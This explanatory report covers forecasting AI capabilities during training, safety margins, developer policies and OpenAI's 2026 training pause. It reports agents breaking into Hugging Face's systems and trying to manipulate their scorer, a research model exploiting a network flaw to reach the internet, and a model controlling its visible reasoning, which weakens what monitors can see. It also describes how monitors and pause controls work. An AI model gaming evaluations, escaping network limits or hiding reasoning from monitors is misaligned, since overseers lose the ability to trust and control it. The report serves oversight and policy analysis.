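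The best way to allow for elicitation is to elicit the early checkpoints themselves. The team copies each checkpoint, gives the copy the tools and a short version of the final training, and extrapolates the copies' scores. Adding a fixed bonus to the ordinary curve is less reliable because the gap between ordinary and elicited scores can grow during the run. Suppose checkpoints at 5% and 20% of the run's compute score 20% and 30% as they are, and 35% and 51% after elicitation. If both scores rise linearly with the log of compute, the ordinary score should reach 42% at the end of the run and the elicited score 70%. A forecaster who added the first checkpoint's 15-point gap to 42% would predict 57%, 13 points below the elicited forecast.

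Short elicitation runs can still miss capabilities that a longer run would find, so the top of the forecast range should be higher than the elicited curve. The team can estimate how much higher by comparing what short elicitation achieved at checkpoints of its past models with what the finished systems later did. The forecast also needs a date, because better prompts, tools and training methods keep arriving after a run ends. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can apply these improvements to the same model.

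## How developers' safety policies use forecasts made during training

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers choose these abilities in advance and set out how and when they will test for them, and how the results will affect training and release.

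Some safeguards have to be in place before training ends. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the High capability level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, which could open up new routes to severe harm, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI can test a finished model for High capability and delay its release until the safeguards are ready, but waiting for the final score would be too late for the Critical level.

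Safeguards also take time to build. Engineers may have to cut training computers off from the internet, rebuild shared software or monitor everything a model does. Some tests are slow too. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. No company can run a trial like that on every checkpoint, so it has to judge what the model will become able to do before the next trial. A company that keeps training without a written forecast is still assuming that the model will stay below the threshold until the next test.

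### Working out a margin

The usual precaution is to act before the score reaches the dangerous level. The margin is the distance between that level and the score at which the developer starts to prepare. A simple formula is

margin = r × (t + l) + e

where r is the gain in points per month, t is the number of months between tests, l is the lead time for safeguards in months, and e is an allowance for error.

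Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous. The model gains 4 points a month, the developer tests it monthly, safeguards take two months to build, and the allowance for error is 3 points. The model can gain 12 points during the month between tests and the two months of building. Adding the allowance gives a margin of 15 points, so the developer should start preparing at 45. In the worst case, the model scores just under 45 at one test, and work on the safeguards begins a month later, when it scores about 49. When the safeguards are ready two months after that, the model is at about 57, which leaves the 3 points allowed for error.

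The right allowance depends on how much risk the developer accepts. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, an allowance of 3 points leaves about a 7% chance of overshooting in this worst case. Reducing the chance to 1% requires an allowance of 4.7 points.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time and keeps the allowance at 3 points.

| Situation | Gain per month | Months between tests | Lead time in months | Margin | Score at which to act |
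|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 45 |
| Weekly tests | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 12 | 48 |
| Constant tests | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 49 |
| Safeguards built in advance | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 53 |
| Progress 90% faster | 7.6 | 1 | 2 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

The last row is based on a real increase in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. A developer who had based the margin on the old rate would still be waiting for a score of 45. A model just under that score and improving at the new rate would reach 60 in about two months, but the safeguards would take three. The model would be unprotected for about a month, even though every test had run on schedule.

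If the score might suddenly jump by j points between tests, the margin has to grow by j points. In the original example, a developer allowing for a 20-point jump would have to act at 25, and would then build safeguards for many models that would never reach 60. In the bouncing-ball run that Sun and colleagues described, the training score went from near zero to about 70%. A jump that large could take a model past 60 from any starting score, so the developer would need the safeguards before the run began.

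Developers can also pause training, which makes r zero. The lead time then drops out of the formula, and the margin falls to 7 points, the same as if the safeguards already existed. But a pause leaves expensive computers idle, and it doesn't reduce the risk from a checkpoint that has already crossed the threshold. Someone could still steal that checkpoint, and the company's own staff may already be using it.

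### From multiples of compute to judgement

The first safety policies scheduled tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for one after every doubling. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for one after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further fine-tuning.

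If a model's score rises log-linearly by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, it gains 3 points when compute doubles, 6 when it grows fourfold and 8 when it grows sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also asked for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase. Since a model could score just below the threshold and then train until its compute had grown fourfold before the next test, only a 1.5-fold increase, or less than 2 points on this trend, was left for building safeguards and for errors.

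Reasoning models made these intervals hard to apply. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Ord calculated that early increases in RL can raise scores a lot while barely changing total compute, so a rule based on total compute would not require a test. Effective compute is supposed to include such gains, but to calculate it, a developer first has to make a rough estimate of how much pretraining the RL was worth.

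When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it doubled the maximum time between full rounds of tests to six months. It said quarterly testing had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The revised policy also called for informal forecasts of whether more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round. These were early forecasts in the sense used here, but the policy did not call for a range or a comparison with a forecast of no change.

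The third version, from February 2026, relies on risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report's conclusions have to hold until the next one, and in that time the model in the example would gain 12 to 24 points. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a 186-page report from August 2026. In it, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the listed safeguards.

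Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to the margin formula. Its February 2025 version replaced the fixed multiples with an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up and the buffer before that level looks too small, the company can test more often or move the threshold. A September revision added safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The policy does not specify how many points or months the buffer should cover, so outsiders can't tell whether an alert came early enough.

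OpenAI's framework also leaves the size of the margin to judgement. Internal safety leaders review the evidence and make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025), a Bloomberg brief, reported in December that the company was planning as if new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. Planning this way as a precaution took no curve fitting and gave the company useful time to prepare.

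### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly commits developers of the most capable models to forecasting. Its safety chapter asks them to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

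The code also calls for light tests during development, at points developers set by time, compute or stage of training. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin. It should allow for gains in ability after the test, for poor elicitation, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Gains after the test correspond to r × (t + l) in the formula, and the other two belong in the allowance for error. The code doesn't give numbers for any of the three.

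In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit this code and a California law on frontier AI. The new document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for how the company handles the most serious risks. Unlike the older document, it depends on the compute thresholds in the law.

Those legal thresholds have the same weakness as the old testing schedules. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. A regulator waiting for a run to pass 10²⁶ operations would have missed those models.

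### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's best-documented decision to slow training began with two separate events. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the agents also tried to manipulate the system scoring them, though they did little tangible damage. In response, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let workloads resume as it secured them.

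The second event was the test results for Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts.

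OpenAI then began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and stopped any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as intended and accept human oversight. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and work on products continued.

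Early coverage tended to treat the two events as one. Axios took Altman's comment about capabilities outstripping safety work as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), links the two-week halt to the Hugging Face incident and the need to secure the systems used for training. The Astra results made that work more urgent and led to extra rules for Astra.

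The new safeguards include detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they are expected to stop the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation spent running the model) that it covers. If a team starts counting that overhead partway through a run, the score will seem to rise more slowly per GPU-hour.

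On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, the company's first at the Critical level.

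### What OpenAI forecast and what it measured

Very little of this was forecasting from early checkpoints. The statement of 7 August was a judgement about a model that already existed, based on strong but incomplete results. More tests had confirmed that judgement by 1 September. OpenAI published no curve of Astra's cybersecurity scores during training, no probability that the model would reach the threshold, and no date by which it expected the model to do so.

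The decision to hold back the largest run involved an informal forecast. That run was for future versions of Astra, whose abilities nobody could measure yet, and OpenAI expected the risks to grow with capability. Smaller runs could show whether the safeguards worked and whether the training encouraged bad behaviour. They were weaker evidence about what the large run would produce, since some abilities may appear only at larger scale, as the hide-and-seek experiments showed. When OpenAI explained the restart, it cited the new safety and security requirements rather than any prediction from the smaller runs.

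The dates roughly show the lead time in a real case. The large run restarted three weeks after the first warning about Astra, and the release came nearly four weeks after the warning. Work on security had already begun in July, so the full lead time was longer. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. If Astra had already reached that level by 7 August, part of its development happened before the stricter controls existed. A forecast would have had to come at least three weeks earlier to prevent that.

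Any forecast made for the large run before the pause would also have needed updating, because OpenAI changed the training recipe. It now uses its main alignment methods at more stages of RL on its most capable models. These methods include rewards that more strongly discourage unsafe behaviour and training that makes models more honest about what they did.

### Evidence required before training continues

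The new controls did not prevent another incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop all generation by research models within 35 seconds of an order. This makes pausing faster, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

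Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier RL run without structured safety documentation. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, though it acknowledges that AI is harder to document as rigorously because new abilities emerge at each level. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the standards.

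In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes tracking how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at successive steps of RL training. The results help it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A developer could extrapolate this rate like any other score, but flags for serious behaviour should be rare, which makes the curve noisy. Suppose the monitors flag 2 answers in one block of steps and 8 in the next. Even if the true rate had not changed, 8 or more of the 10 flags would fall in the second block about 5% of the time. A developer tracking dozens of behaviours will see some of them rise like this by chance.

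The monitors can also miss bad behaviour, and the number of flags changes with the tasks in training. A run that moves from mathematics to computer administration may produce more flags simply because the model has more ways to misbehave. The flags are most useful for deciding what people should investigate next. OpenAI combines them with fixed tests, records of internal use and AI auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour.

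### Kaplan's measures and Amodei's speed limits

Anthropic's proposals of late 2026 also aim to give safety work more time. In September, its chief executive called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could catch up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Under one possible arrangement, once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before training it further or releasing it.

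At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successor, and limits on the pace of the whole frontier. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as products. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one.

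In the original example, a rule that halved the rate of gain would reduce the margin from 15 points to 9. The proposed wait would have a less certain effect. It would last long enough to build safeguards that take two months, but people could still work on the successor with help from older models, so progress would slow by an unknown amount but not stop.

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of the rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. A company that needs six weeks for such work can't wait for a test to show that the work is necessary, so the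 delay is an example of acting on a forecast.

In a December paper, Kaplan considers what developers should measure to set such limits. According to Faisal's report, Kaplan regards pretraining loss as a lower bound on what a model can do. That limits its use for safety, which usually depends on the most a model might be able to do. Besides capability scores and monitoring tests, Kaplan would measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. This affects any safety margin, because capabilities grow faster when research does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing the share of AI research that AI performs, along with figures on how well people oversee its agents and what the company uses its compute for.

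Monitoring is one of the safeguards these measures are meant to check, and it may get harder. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. IT之家 reports that one recent Claude model was better than earlier ones at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still expects monitors to catch specific kinds of misconduct if developers improve the monitors as fast as the models they watch. If a safeguard can become outdated in this way, a developer has to forecast both when it will be needed and how long it will keep working.

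Outside researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also support a limit on loss, alongside other measures, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. However, they consider it open to manipulation and less useful than other ways of slowing down.

### Could frequent testing replace forecasting?

A developer could reasonably put effort into tests instead of forecasts. A test measures what the model can do now, while even the best forecaster in the Tea Leaves benchmark had a typical error on RL runs more than half as large as that of the last-value forecast. Automated tests take little staff time, and they can catch a sudden rise that no curve would have predicted. If a developer tests every checkpoint and can stop a run within a minute, the quality of the forecast may not seem to matter.

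Testing more often does not shorten the time needed to build safeguards. In the original example, moving from monthly to constant testing lowers the margin from 15 points to 11. The remaining 11 points cover the two months of safeguard work and the allowance for error. A developer who tests constantly and makes no forecast will learn the exact day the model crosses the threshold, but will still need two months to build the safeguards.

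A willingness to pause answers much of this objection, and OpenAI's actions in August are evidence that a large company will sometimes do so. But the company also described great cost and delays to its research. A developer that expects to lose ground to competitors has a strong reason to interpret a borderline result favourably, and starting on safeguards two months earlier avoids that choice. Forecasts are therefore most valuable for safeguards that take a long time to prepare, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. For abilities that may appear suddenly, frequent tests and a quick way to stop training are more useful than a more elaborate forecasting curve.

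Frequent tests also have to be hard enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that developers justify releasing a model partly by citing tests it fails, and that few such tests are left. Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Once a model gets every answer right, the test can no longer show how fast the model is improving or how far past the threshold it has gone. The developer then can't get a value for r, even by running the same test more often.

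### Who checks the forecast

The developer supplies nearly every number used to calculate the margin, and it has an interest in keeping the margin small. In the original example, estimating the gain at 3 points a month instead of 4 lowers the margin from 15 points to 12, and nobody outside the company would have the data to dispute that estimate. The developer also chooses the tests, how much elicitation to do and what level counts as dangerous. Several slightly optimistic choices, none of them dishonest, can together lead to a late warning.

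Critics have made the same point about pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for the original November date and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in a filing where a false statement would have legal consequences.

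OpenAI now gives some outside evaluators more access. Its November agreement with Apollo Research is one of four, and the others are with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, access can include source code and conversations with the researchers responsible. thezvi welcomes this but notes it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

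Redactions can leave readers with very little to check. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of private evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant.

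Legislation could require outside checks, but the rules would need careful drafting. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal from June under which developers would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that required reports would be hard to game, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another to govern its own decisions.

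Anyone who has both the predictions and the results can score a forecast. A developer could give its evaluators a middle estimate and an 80% range before each round of tests, and the evaluators could later publish how often the results fell inside the range without revealing the scores. If five or fewer of ten independent forecasts had results inside their ranges, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, since well-calibrated 80% ranges would do that badly only about 3% of the time. The developer would then have to widen its margin, and it would have the record of past accuracy that the European code asks it to take into account.
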